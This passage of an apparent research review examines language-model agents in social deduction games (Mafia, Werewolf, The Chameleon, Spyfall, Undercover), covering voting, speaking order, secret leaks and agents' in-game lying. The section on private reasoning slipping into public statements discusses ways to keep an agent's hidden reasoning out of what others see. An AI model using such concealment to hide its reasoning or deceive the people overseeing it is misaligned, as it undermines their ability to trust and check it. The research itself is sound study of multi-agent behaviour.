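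A more serious limitation is that nearly all the players were copies of one model. In a single series of 30 games, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 played the mafia against a town of Haiku agents, and the town's win rate fell by 22 percentage points (uncertainty range 2 to 42). Better liars could remove much of the town's advantage, but 30 games are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

### Why silent towns can do worse than chance

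Silent towns never beat the blind baseline, and in six of the nine compositions they did clearly worse. With five mafia among 16 players, they won 2.8% of games, whereas blind voting would have won about 15%.

In *Vote-Left*, Knight (2026) offers a likely explanation based on the television game *The Traitors*, which has nearly the same rules. If each citizen votes at random, a few mafia members who vote together can often decide the result, and nobody can tell their votes from random ones. With 20 players and three traitors, the traitors win 77.6% of games when the group removes a random player, but 95.6% when the other players each vote at random and the traitors vote together.

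Knight's remedy needs no discussion once the players have agreed on an order. Everyone votes for the next surviving player in that order, so each player receives one vote and a random tie-break decides who is eliminated. Anyone who votes differently gives themselves away, and the others vote them out. Near the end of the game this punishment would come too late, so the honest players go back to voting at random. In the 20-player example, the rule raises the honest players' chance of winning from 4.4% to 20.0%.

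*Optimal Strategy in the Werewolf Game* (2024) points out that the mafia can also gain by voting as a bloc late in the game, once they make up half of the players and no longer need to hide.

The mafia's choice of victims at night may also matter. In Huang and Xiao's games, citizens who had voted for a mafia member that day were more likely to die that night. This pattern was strongest in silent games, where votes were the only sign of whom a citizen suspected, so a silent town may lose its most accurate voters first. Huang and Xiao did not run experiments to separate the effect of the night kills from that of coordinated voting.

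### Agreement without information

When agents speak in turn, later speakers can react to earlier ones. In these games, this mostly led them to repeat what others had said, though it could also help them test each other's claims.

Huang and Xiao looked at landslides, days on which at least three-quarters of the votes fell on one player. These were about as common when agents spoke in turn (13.8% of days) as when they wrote simultaneously (13.3%). But landslides after simultaneous statements hit mafia members at 2.53 times the chance rate, compared with only 1.08 times for those after turn-by-turn discussion. On all other days, towns with simultaneous statements hit mafia members at 1.06 times the chance rate, so most of their edge came from the landslides.

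This difference makes sense if we treat each statement as evidence. Ten agents who accuse the same player without seeing each other's statements have each found something suspicious, but if nine of them speak after hearing the first, they may agree only because of what the first one said.

When players spoke in turn, later statements named the first speaker 49% of the time, compared with 18% for a player in the same nominal position when everyone wrote at once. The town voted out the first speaker 1.66 times as often as expected by chance, and that speaker was usually a citizen.

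The agents copied each other's words more than their votes. When the first speaker accused someone, 84% of later statements named the accused, compared with 62% after a similar accusation in simultaneous play. But the accused received 34% of the votes, compared with 43% in simultaneous play. Landslides account for only about two-fifths of the accuracy that towns lost by speaking in turn. On days without a landslide, these towns still did worse than chance, at 0.82 times the expected rate.

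Speaking order also matters in cooperative discussions. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model debate exam questions with two weaker ones. When the strong model and the weaker ones initially disagreed and the group settled on one side's answer, the strong model prevailed 79.8% of the time if it spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. In both settings later speakers responded heavily to the first speaker, but going first gave an agent influence in the debates and brought suspicion in Mafia.

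It is hard to say whether newer models would do better. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend songs, with or without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. All 13 models moved away from their independent choices when they saw the counts, but models that reason before answering followed the crowd much less on average. Haiku 4.5 was one of the models tested without reasoning, and Huang and Xiao also ran it with extended thinking off. The song results suggest speaking in turn might do less harm to reasoning models.

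Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, give a reason to doubt that. In their mathematical model, discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority only if agents hide their disagreement less often than

*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

Here *γ* is the net rate at which seeing disagreement leads agents to the right answer, and *a* is the rate at which agents who publicly go along with the majority come to agree with it privately. If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, discussion can still work as long as agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. When Mansuri and colleagues turned off the agents' reasoning, *a* fell and groups gained more from discussion. All of these agents were trying to reach the right answer, but in Mafia some agents benefit from a wrong one.

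### The role claim that citizens made and the mafia did not

Mafia members in these games leaked their role most clearly by not claiming to have another one. In the first games with simultaneous statements, before the agents had any notes, 91% of citizens' opening statements included a role claim such as "I am a citizen," compared with 30% of the mafia's, although a mafia member could have falsely made the same claim.

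A player who made no claim about their role was therefore suspicious. In a group of 13 citizens and three mafia, we would expect about 1.2 citizens and 2.1 mafia to make no claim. A player who made none would then have about a 64% chance (2.1/3.3) of being mafia, compared with 18.75% for a player picked at random.

The towns acted on this, and almost all the mafia members they removed on the first day had made no claim. The table shows how often groups without notes removed a mafia member in their first vote.

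| Form of discussion | First votes that hit a mafia member | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous statements | 13 of 23 | 4.3 |
| Silence | 7 of 25 | 4.5 |
| Speaking in turn | 1 of 23 | 4.3 |

With simultaneous statements, the first vote picked a mafia member three times as often as expected by chance. The missing claim accounted for about 40% of what set mafia members apart in these votes, and other cues accounted for the rest. The result from silent games could be due to chance.

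Speaking in turn allowed the mafia to hide, because they could copy the claims of citizens who had spoken before them instead of inventing a lie. Mafia members made a claim 2% of the time when they had heard none, and 39% of the time after hearing three. Braverman and colleagues similarly required simultaneous announcements in their number draw so that the mafia could not react to what others had announced.

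### How the cue disappeared

The citizens soon gave up this advantage. By the second and third generations, only 21% of them claimed to be citizens on the first day, and the figure later settled at 13%. The mafia nearly stopped making this claim. The accuracy of first-day votes fell from 3.0 times the chance rate to 1.7 and then 1.2.

A claim to be a citizen was still strong evidence in later generations, when only four of the 935 players who made one were mafia. But most citizens no longer made the claim, so not making one was only weak evidence of being mafia. In a game with 13 citizens and three mafia, about 11 citizens and all three mafia would now say nothing about their role, so a player who made no claim would have only a 21% chance of being mafia.

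Since the agents carried only their notes from one game to the next, the notes must have caused the change. Huang and Xiao tested this by giving groups fixed notes in games with 16 players and three mafia. Groups with blank notes again made many claims and won 31 of 40 games. With notes from the 60th generation, citizens claimed only 2% to 24% of the time. All six sets of notes led to worse votes than blank notes, and the difference was clear for five.

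The lost cue can't fully explain why the notes hurt play, because votes were also worse from the second day onward. After sixty generations of experience, these agents were worse at the game than they were at the start. Notes from groups with simultaneous statements and notes from silent groups both had this effect.

The notes rarely told citizens not to claim, at least early on. In the median series, that advice first appeared in the 19th generation, long after the claims had stopped. Second-generation citizens whose notes didn't mention claims made them only 18.8% of the time. Huang and Xiao could not rule out that having any strategy notes in the prompt makes the model open with analysis instead of an introduction. Citizens whose notes advised claiming did so 79% of the time, so the habit could in principle have survived.

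### What it costs to make a claim

Citizens had some reason to keep quiet. In games with simultaneous statements, the mafia killed citizens who had claimed their role 1.37 times as often as expected. A believable claim helps the town decide whom to trust, but it also makes the player a good target at night, because the mafia can infer that the town is unlikely to vote that player out.

The claimer therefore runs the risk, while the whole town benefits because the players who don't claim stand out. That benefit shrinks when other citizens stop claiming.

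Lying didn't help the mafia much either. Across all games with simultaneous statements, they falsely claimed to be citizens in only 60 of 27,972 statements. The town voted out these liars 1.79 times as often as expected, though this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.01 to 2.68. The lie itself may not have given them away, since mafia members may have claimed only when they were already under suspicion. All these figures come from recorded games in which Huang and Xiao did not make some agents claim and others stay quiet, so the figures can't show whether claims caused the deaths.

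The risk was far greater for a detective, Mafia's counterpart to the Seer. In a version with a detective, 26 players and four mafia, 40 of the 46 detectives who announced themselves died the following night. No mafia member pretended to be the detective in these 120 games, so the announcements were reliable, but the town got little further use out of the players who made them. Towns with a detective won 65.0% of games and similar towns without one won 60.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Huang and Xiao calculate that a detective whom everyone trusted should have raised the town's win rate to 77.0%.

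Braverman and colleagues describe a strategy that shows how much a detective could achieve with better planning. The detective says nothing at first and collects the names of citizens, which are more useful than the names of mafia members. The detective then privately sends the surviving citizens on the list each other's names and asks the town to vote the detective out, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then vote as a bloc, much as the mafia do. With this strategy, one detective makes a large town the favorite unless the mafia are a fixed share of the population, rather than a number close to its square root.

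The agents in Huang and Xiao's games could not send private messages, but Braverman and colleagues also describe a public version, in which the detective waits until the list covers more than half of the living players and then publishes it. The listed citizens then have a majority, so it doesn't matter that the mafia can read their names. However, the detective has to survive for most of the game without revealing anything, which is much less likely.

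### Seventy players and eight statements a day

Discussion among dozens of agents produces more text than a model can handle, so in some games Huang and Xiao gave each agent only a random sample of 8 or 12 of the day's statements, drawn separately for each agent. The table shows the change in tilt relative to silent games.

| Statements each agent read per day | 46 players, 5 mafia | 70 players, 6 mafia |
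|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
| 12 | +0.39 | −0.30 |
| All | +0.80 | Did not fit |

Only the results for eight statements at 70 players and for all statements at 46 players are clearly different from zero. At 70 players, agents who read eight statements a day voted worse than agents who read none.

The effect on win rates is less clear. The 70-player towns won 10 of 40 games when agents read eight statements, 18 when they read 12, and 16 when they played in silence. A difference as large as the one between 10 and 16 wins would arise by chance about one time in seven. Towns that read 12 statements voted worse overall than silent towns but won slightly more often, because they voted badly early in the game and better near the end, when an elimination is more likely to decide the result.

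Huang and Xiao conclude that limited discussion helps less at 70 players than at 46. But an agent who reads eight statements sees 18% of what the others say in the smaller group and only 12% in the larger one, so the comparison changes both the group size and the share of the discussion each agent reads. It might be fairer to compare 8 statements at 46 players with 12 at 70, since both are about 17% or 18% of the total. The larger group still does worse, by 0.53, but neither group's figure is clearly different from zero by itself.

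Each 70-player result also comes from a single series of groups, and another of Huang and Xiao's experiments shows that a single series can be misleading. In their first series at 16 players, notes written in silent games seemed to work better in games with discussion, and vice versa. They ran two more series to check, but one showed the same tendency only weakly, the other showed the reverse, and the overall effect disappeared.

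There is also no simple rule for how much each agent should read. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) predicted that groups of 32 agents would always reach the right answer to a true-or-false question if each agent read fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average. In the experiment, the groups reached it less than half the time, mainly because the wording of the claims had already biased the agents toward one answer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that group size had uneven effects in a simple coordination game and that these effects differed between models, which is another reason not to extend the results for Haiku to other groups.

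A full discussion among 100 players was impossible with this set-up, because an agent that survived to the end would have had to process about 330,000 tokens and the model could take in only 200,000. Summaries or a model with a larger context window would ease that limit, but Huang and Xiao did not test whether a town of 100 would then vote any better.

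## The Chameleon and Spyfall: proving who you are without revealing the secret

In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, citizens could not prove their role, because a mafia member could make the same claim. In The Chameleon, players in the majority can offer better evidence because they share a secret word, and a player who clearly knows it is unlikely to be the outsider. But the outsider hears everything they say and can win by working out the word.

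### The rules

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, analyzed The Chameleon mathematically and then had language models play it. Everyone sees a category and a list of 16 possible words. One player is the chameleon, who knows its own role but not which word is the secret. The others know the word but not who the chameleon is. Each player gives a one-word clue, in random order, and then they vote. If they vote out the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If they catch the chameleon, it gets one guess at the word and still wins if it is right.

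In a sample game, the category is historical periods, the secret is the Industrial Revolution, and the four clues are "factory," "steam," "textiles" and "coal."

If *C* is the chance that the group catches the chameleon, and *G* is the chance that a caught chameleon then guesses the word, the group wins with probability

*C* × (1 − *G*).

Merlin's side in Avalon faces a similar trade-off, but there only one player has to be discreet. Here every member of the majority does.

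### Why a convincing clue helps the chameleon

Suppose the chameleon speaks first, so it picks one of the 16 words at random and gives a clue for it. The other players should then judge a first clue by *R*, how many times more likely a player who knows the secret is to give it than a player who picked a word at random. A clue that fits the secret and three other words equally well, and none of the remaining 12, has an *R* of 4.

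In a four-player group, a member starts with odds of 2 to 1 that any given other player is also a member. If that player gives this clue, the odds rise fourfold, to 8 to 1. But when a member gives it, the chameleon's chance of guessing the secret also rises fourfold, from 1/16 to 1/4. The two factors are always equal because each is the ratio of how well the clue fits the secret to how well it fits the average word on the list. A clue that fits only the secret is therefore the strongest possible evidence of membership, but it also reveals the secret to the chameleon.

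The group's position is worse than this calculation suggests. Each clue helps clear only the player who gave it, while the chameleon can combine all of them. If three clues each fit four words, there may be only one word that fits all three. A chameleon who speaks late can also use the earlier clues to choose a convincing one.

### Concealing and revealing strategies

In their theoretical analysis, Karabag and colleagues assume that the players agree on a strategy before the game and that the chameleon knows this strategy but not the secret word. They begin with strategies that ignore earlier clues. Such a strategy gives the probability that a player uses each clue for each possible secret word.

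The group's simplest strategy is to give the same meaningless clue whatever the word is and always vote for player 1. Player 1 is the chameleon in a quarter of four-player games, and a chameleon that has learned nothing guesses wrong 15 times out of 16. The group therefore wins 1/4 × 15/16 = 15/64 of its games, or about 23%.

A concealing strategy uses similar clues for every word. Karabag and colleagues measure similarity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of clue probabilities *P* and *Q*, it is

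KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*r*) × log(*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)),

where the sum runs over all clues *r*. It is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For example, suppose players say "white" 60% of the time and "cold" 40% of the time when the word is snow, and the reverse when it is hail. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08.

If no pair of words has a divergence above *α*, and there are *N* players and *K* words, the published limit on the group's chance of winning is

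1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × √((*K* − 1)*α*/*K*).

The limit holds because the chameleon can pick a word at random and give a clue for it. Its clue then looks much like everyone else's, so the group votes for it only slightly more often than for any other player. With four players, 16 words and an *α* of 0.08, the formula gives 30%.

However, the published proof omits a factor of *N* in its sum of the small differences between players. Correcting this changes the second term to ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × √((*K* − 1)*α*/*K*) and raises the limit in the example to 46%. The proof therefore shows that concealing groups usually fail to catch the chameleon when their clues for different words are very similar, but it doesn't establish this for less similar clues.

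Concealing strategies do protect the word. A second result limits the chameleon's chance of identifying it from the clues to 1/*K* + ((*K* − 1)/*K*) × √((*N* − 1)*α*). This limit is about 52% in the example and falls to 1/16 as *α* approaches zero.

A revealing strategy uses clearly different clues for every pair of words. Here the measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between the two words' probabilities for each clue. It is 0.4 for snow and hail in the example, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when two words have no clues in common. If every pair is at least *α* apart, the group's chance of winning is at most

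6(*K* − 1) × e^(−*c*(*N* − 1)),

where *c* is larger when the clues are more distinct. The chameleon can compare the words two at a time, checking whether the clues it has heard look more like those for one word or the other. Each extra clue makes a mistake less likely, so the limit falls exponentially as the group grows. The theorem and a step in its proof disagree about the exact value of *c*, but not about the exponential fall. This result is mainly about large groups. With 16 words, the number in front of the exponential is 90, so the limit can exceed 100% when there are only three clues.

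If each clue fits only one word, the chameleon learns the secret from the first clue it hears. It gives itself away only if it speaks first and bases its clue on the wrong word, which happens in 15/64 of four-player games. Even then, it hears the other clues before its final guess, so the group never wins.

### Narrowing the list gradually

Karabag and colleagues also describe a strategy that does better than saying nothing. Each clue rules out some of the words but leaves the rest equally likely. The example below uses 15 words because the number of words must be divisible by one more than the number of players.

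The first player names 12 words that include the secret. The second keeps nine of them, the third six and the fourth three. A chameleon must also rule out three words on its turn, without knowing which are safe to remove. It removes the secret one time in five if it speaks first, one in four if second, one in three if third and one in two if last.

A chameleon that removes the secret exposes itself to everyone who knows the word. The remaining players then give empty clues, and the group votes the chameleon out. The chameleon can infer that the secret is one of the three words it removed, but it guesses wrong two-thirds of the time. If nobody has removed the secret, the players all vote for player 1, and the chameleon guesses from the three remaining words.

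The chameleon exposes itself in 32% of games, the average of the four risks. In another 20%, it speaks first, makes no mistake and is voted out anyway. The group therefore catches it in 52% of games and wins 52% × 2/3, or about 35%. If the players said nothing, the group would win 23% of games with 15 possible secret words.

More generally, if each player removes *l* words, this strategy wins with a probability of at least

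((log(*N* + 1) + 0.4)/*N*) × ((*l* − 1)/*l*).

This also declines as the group grows, but more slowly than the 1/*N* chance of catching the chameleon with a blind vote.

Real players have no agreed code for "one of these 12 words," and a clue such as "cold" divides a list only roughly. Karabag and colleagues acknowledge that the original game has no planning stage, but argue that copies of one model share the same knowledge and reasoning, which is similar to agreeing on a strategy. The do-nothing strategy is a more realistic benchmark because players need to do little more than say a meaningless word and vote for player 1.

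### The models caught the chameleon and lost

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-agent games for each pairing of models. They left out the discussion that the original rules place before the vote, so the agents voted right after giving their clues. The table shows games in which all four agents used the same model.

| Model | Group caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Group won |
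|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

Every group won less than the 23% of games it could have won by ignoring the secret. GPT-5's groups won none of the 84 games that were counted. The researchers discarded the other 16%, mostly because an answer ran too long. GPT-5's groups would have won 60% of the time if they had caught the chameleon just as often without revealing anything about the word.

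A better model did not help the group here, because the chameleon improved too. GPT-4o groups caught a GPT-5 chameleon in 43% of games, compared with 66% for a GPT-4o chameleon.

The first clue revealed the most about the secret. GPT-4.1 could identify the secret about 85% of the time from the first member's clue alone, and about 95% of the time from all three clues. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later clues may add less because players notice how much the group has already revealed and become more careful. A simpler explanation is that the first player has already used the most obvious clue.

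The chameleon didn't need much skill to exploit these clues. The researchers replaced it with a formula that ranked the words by how often web pages containing each word also contained the clue. After one clue from a GPT-4o group, the formula picked the right word about 40% of the time.

The clues in Llama's games were narrow. For example, when the secret was Machu Picchu, from a list of world wonders, the members said "Inca," "Andes" and "Peru." When it was Burger King, they said "Whopper," "bun" and "patty."

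Groups won less often when there were more players, as the theory predicts. Llama's groups won 14% of three-player games but only 3% of eight-player games, where they would have won about 12% by saying nothing.

### Asking for vaguer clues and forcing them

The standard prompt already warned players that an obvious clue could help the chameleon. In a further test, Karabag and colleagues asked members to play at level 1 on a scale from 1 (very cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing).

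They also steered the model by directly changing its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes from text to determine its next word. They recorded the hidden states while the model followed instructions to play at level 3 and at level 9, and took the difference between the two averages. During new games, they added a multiple of this difference to the hidden states, in the direction of concealment, whenever a member chose a clue. They needed recordings from only four games in one category.

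| Members' model | Group caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Group won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Llama, told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen3, told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

The instruction hardly changed how often either group won. Steering had more effect on the clues. For Machu Picchu, steered members said "mountain," "fog" and "terrain," which could describe several of the other wonders.

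Llama's results illustrate the trade-off in the theory. Steering cut correct guesses of the word from 86% to 48%, and a drop that large would arise by chance only about once in 700 experiments. But the group also caught the chameleon half as often, slightly less than by voting at random. With Qwen3, steering did not reduce the catch rate, but the fall in correct guesses could be luck, as could the increase in wins for both models. Both steered groups still won less often than a group that said nothing, and against a GPT-5 chameleon they won only 7% and 3% of games.

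Without special instructions, Llama's hidden states resembled those it produced when told to play at level 6. Karabag and colleagues infer that the model tries to strike a balance but underestimates how much others can work out. This fits the results at level 1, where the chameleon still guessed the word in 68% of the games in which the group caught it. To get noticeably vaguer clues, the researchers had to shift Llama's hidden states by more than twice the full range that instructions produced.

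### When the group discusses the clues

In the SOCIALGYM tournament, He and colleagues included The Chameleon, with five players and one discussion turn each between the clues and the vote. Five of the ten models gave the secret word itself as their clue in at least some games. Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game, including one in which all four members gave the clue "sleet" when the secret was sleet.

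GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but their groups named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's group members hinted at rugby with "scrum," "tackle," "ruck" and "lineout." One of them then said that "the clues scrum, tackle, ruck and lineout all point to rugby."

Players are expected to justify their suspicions during the discussion. They would naturally do this by saying which clues fit the word and which one doesn't, but it's hard to explain why a clue doesn't fit rugby without mentioning rugby. A player could instead say that one clue seems out of place among the others, but this is less convincing, and the chameleon could say it too. The Seer in Werewolf has a similar problem, because explaining the source of an accusation makes it more convincing but also reveals the Seer's role.

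In games where nobody had given the word as a clue, a caught chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if a member had named it in discussion and 15% of the time if nobody had. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as more revealing clues in the groups that named the word. He and colleagues checked 40 of the leaks by hand and found that in four the player had mentioned the word only as one possibility.

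If naming the word accounts for the whole gap, it cuts the win rate of a group that catches the chameleon from 85% to 37%. A discussion in which somebody names the word would then have to make the group 2.3 times as likely to catch the chameleon to leave its overall chance of winning unchanged. That is impossible for a group that would catch the chameleon more than 44% of the time without discussion.

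GPT-5-mini's members cast 82% of their votes for the chameleon, compared with 25% expected by chance. But when GPT-5-mini played every seat, the chameleon won all 30 games. Across the ten models, the chameleon won 90% to 100% of self-play games.

Neither study shows whether the group would do better without the discussion, because Karabag and colleagues left it out of all their games and He and colleagues included it in all of theirs. The results are hard to compare across the two studies because the models, word lists and group sizes differ. An experiment could settle the question by keeping the clues, playing the same deals with and without the discussion, and recording how often the group catches the chameleon and how often the chameleon then guesses the word.

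The prompts may account for some of the leaks. SOCIALGYM's rules mention that the chameleon takes part in the discussion, and the other players can see what it writes there, but nothing warns them that it can also read their messages. He and colleagues note this limitation. People at a table would know that the chameleon could hear them, but a model might write as if only its teammates could read the discussion. Adding a sentence to the prompt would test this. Karabag and colleagues' prompt did warn against obvious clues, and their models still gave revealing ones. A warning about the discussion might still work, because it may be easier for a model to avoid saying one particular word than to judge how much a hint reveals.

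### Leaks in Spyfall

Spyfall is a similar game in which players question one another. Everyone except the spy knows a secret location. A player who asks or answers too vaguely looks like the spy, and one who is too specific helps the spy identify the location.

In SOCIALGYM's four-player version of Spyfall, six of the ten models publicly named the location in 19% to 82% of their games on the majority side, or 11% to 78% excluding cases where the spy had named it first. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o were not among the six, so they could keep a secret while asking and answering questions, even though they usually failed to when explaining their suspicions in The Chameleon.

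*Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) ran 9,000 five-player games in four languages. The secret was a place or a local dish from a list of 30, and the spy could stop the game to guess it but lost if the guess was wrong. In one game, the secret was Jam Gadang, an Indonesian landmark, but the spy guessed Monas, a monument in another part of the country, because the other players had been careful with their questions.

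Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never stated the secret in any language. On the majority side, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B stated it in 17% of English games, 30% of Chinese games and 37% of Indonesian games. Qwen3-8B did so in 9% of Chinese games and no English ones, even though its training included a great deal of Chinese. These rates count only explicit disclosures, so a model that scores zero could still give hints as revealing as "Inca" and "Andes."

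### Is keeping secrets a separate skill?

He and colleagues compared the ten models' scores on other tests with how well the models kept secrets, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Test | Kept the word out of clues (The Chameleon) | Kept the location out of public talk (Spyfall) |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM (tracking who knows what in a conversation) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
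| PrivacyLens (recognizing when sharing is inappropriate) | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro and GPQA (general knowledge and reasoning) | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.51 |

FANToM tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. This ability plausibly matters for secrecy, because a player has to keep in mind that one listener doesn't know the word. But ten models are too few to establish that the correlations in the first row are really higher than those in the last.

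Another privacy test, ConfAIde, at first showed almost no positive relationship, with correlations of −0.32 and 0.09. The original scoring counted a leak whenever the model named the person whose secret was at stake, even outside its proposed reply. When the researchers scored only the proposed reply, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73.

The measure for The Chameleon covers only the clues, so GPT-4o scores perfectly even though its groups named the secret word in 96% of discussions. The correlations therefore don't show whether models that do well on FANToM or PrivacyLens are more likely to keep the word secret during discussion.

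### Undercover: using the leak to blend in

In Undercover, also known as Who Is the Spy, most players receive one word and the minority receives a similar one. Nobody is told which group they are in. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that players must infer everyone's side, including their own, from one another's descriptions of their words. *GIFT* (2026), which uses the game to train models, notes that the majority have to describe their word accurately enough to recognize one another, but not so clearly that the undercover player can infer it and adapt.

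A leak doesn't immediately decide this game, because there is no final guess. To benefit from the leak, the undercover player must notice that its own word is the odd one out and then start describing the other word.

In *LLMARENA*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) had various models play the undercover against four copies of GPT-3.5. Of the seven models they analyzed more closely, only GPT-4 could work out that it was the undercover and adjust its next clue accordingly. GPT-4 described its own word accurately every time but correctly guessed all the other players' words in only 20% of games. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) gives its agents some help with adjusting their clues, by switching any player that decides it is the spy to a separate prompt about concealment.

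In SOCIALGYM's six-player version, only GPT-5-mini switched to describing the majority's word. In one game, the majority had "telescope" and two GPT-5-mini undercovers had "microscope." After a majority player mentioned an observatory, the first undercover said it would take the object to an observatory to study the sky, and the undercovers won. Undercovers who imitated the majority left the game in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word. Since only one model did this, its general skill could explain some of the difference.

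Even so, the undercovers usually lost to strong opponents. Majority players run by strong models cast 90% to 98% of their first-round votes for an undercover, compared with 40% expected by chance. In self-play, the undercovers won 0% to 18% of games with the six strongest models and 45% to 67% with the four weakest. With GPT-5-mini, the minority side won 7% of Undercover games and all Chameleon games.

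The difference between the two games fits the theory of revealing strategies. In both games, clear descriptions help the majority recognize one another. In The Chameleon, they also give a caught opponent the answer it needs to win with its final guess, while in Undercover they help only an opponent that realizes it is in the minority and changes its story before the vote. The final guess may not explain the whole difference, because the games also differ in other ways, such as the number of hidden players.

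In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 four-player games of this kind with nine models in five modes and randomized the speaking order. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by about 1.1 percentage points, even though hearing more descriptions first should make imitation easier. Perhaps these impostors rarely realized that they were the odd one out.

The five modes provide no evidence about the value of discussion. Fu's abstract compares "team-aware" with "team-blind" play, which differ in what the players know, and reports that team-aware agents did worse despite having more information. It reports no comparison between games with and without discussion, or between different ways of talking.

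## How clearly hidden roles show in what agents say

Unlike a secret word, a hidden role can leak without anyone naming it. Role leaks arise in four main ways, illustrated here with Karl and Lena, the werewolves of the example game:

- An agent confesses. Karl says, "As a werewolf, I think we should vote for Ana." The Assassin in AvalonBench announced its role in much this way.
- An agent speaks from the hidden side's point of view. Lena says "we chose Tom," or mentions something that only a werewolf could know.
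- An agent contradicts itself or the facts. Karl claims on the first day to be the Doctor, and on the second says he knows nothing about the night.
- An agent's wording differs slightly from that of innocent players. Lena might explain herself at greater length than villagers do, although no single sentence exposes her. The role claims that Huang and Xiao's mafia members failed to make are a difference of this sort.

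A listener can catch a confession from one sentence, but has to remember what the speaker said earlier to catch a contradiction. A difference in wording between roles may become visible only when a researcher compares hundreds of statements.

### When private reasoning gets into speech

Xu and colleagues describe how an agent can come to confess that it is a werewolf. On each discussion turn, they prompt the agent to write a single reply, with private reasoning followed by a public statement. Each word the model generates depends on the words before it. Karl's agent therefore has to write its statement as a villager right after writing several sentences as a werewolf planning whom to mislead. The model sometimes mixed up the two parts and included its werewolf reasoning in the public statement.

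These agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, so such slips may be much rarer today.

One remedy is for the agent to write three candidate statements and for a small program, trained separately over many games, to pick one. The program gets a large reward for winning and a large penalty for losing, so it should learn to avoid statements that expose a werewolf. If each candidate independently had a one in ten chance of containing a slip, all three would contain one only once in 1,000 turns. But the candidates come from the same model in the same situation, so their slips will coincide more often than if they were independent.

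Xu and colleagues write that this greatly reduced the slips, but they give no count. When they used the trained program only for votes and night actions, and not for statements, the werewolves' win rate fell from 70% to 66%. That drop is within the margin of error, and it would include any benefit of choosing better statements besides fewer slips.

They also suggest, without testing it, that the agent could reason in one call to the model and write its statement in another. Whether this works would depend on what the second call receives. If the prompt includes all the werewolf's reasoning, that reasoning can still show up in the statement. If it includes only an instruction such as "cast doubt on Ana," less can leak, but the agent may accidentally accuse Lena because the prompt doesn't identify her as a fellow werewolf. ReCon, the Avalon agent by Wang and colleagues, instead reviews a draft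 before speaking.

Saying nothing would prevent every slip, but it sharply lowered win rates in another test by Xu and colleagues. They made agents return an empty statement on every turn while their opponents kept talking. Five kinds of agent won 4% to 6% of their games this way, compared with 16% to 30% when they could speak. These results appear to be for the village side, since the figures with discussion match the village win rates elsewhere in the paper. Villagers have less to hide than werewolves, so the test doesn't show how much silence would reduce a werewolf's chances of winning.

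### Statements that contradict the facts

The same agents had trouble keeping up a lie. In one example, a werewolf claimed on the first day to be the Doctor, then said on the second day that it had no information from the night, although a real Doctor would at least know whom they had protected.

How much a contradiction reveals depends on how often innocent players contradict themselves too. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 270 games similar to Among Us. One impostor and five honest players moved around ten rooms, and met to talk and vote when somebody found a body or called a meeting. The players were three 2026 models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The game recorded where everyone was throughout. Afterwards, a language model split each statement into claims, and a program compared them with the record. A human who checked 200 of the results disagreed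 with one.

Impostors lied or were mistaken in 22.1% of their checkable claims, but honest players were also wrong in 15.1% of their claims about where people had been or whom they had seen. In one case an honest player reported seeing someone who was already dead, and in another an impostor did.

A false claim is only weak evidence of guilt. From an honest player's view, each other player starts with a 20% chance of being the impostor, or odds of 1 to 4. If impostors make false claims 22.1% of the time and honest players 15.1% of the time, one false claim multiplies those odds by 22.1/15.1, or about 1.46, which raises the chance to 27%. This figure is rough because the impostors' rate covers more kinds of claims than the honest players' rate.

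The impostors' lies were also crude. Only 1.3% of their false claims were close to the truth, such as saying "I was there the whole time" after a brief visit. The rest flatly contradicted the record. Other players don't have the record, though, so a crude lie may still work if none of them saw what happened.

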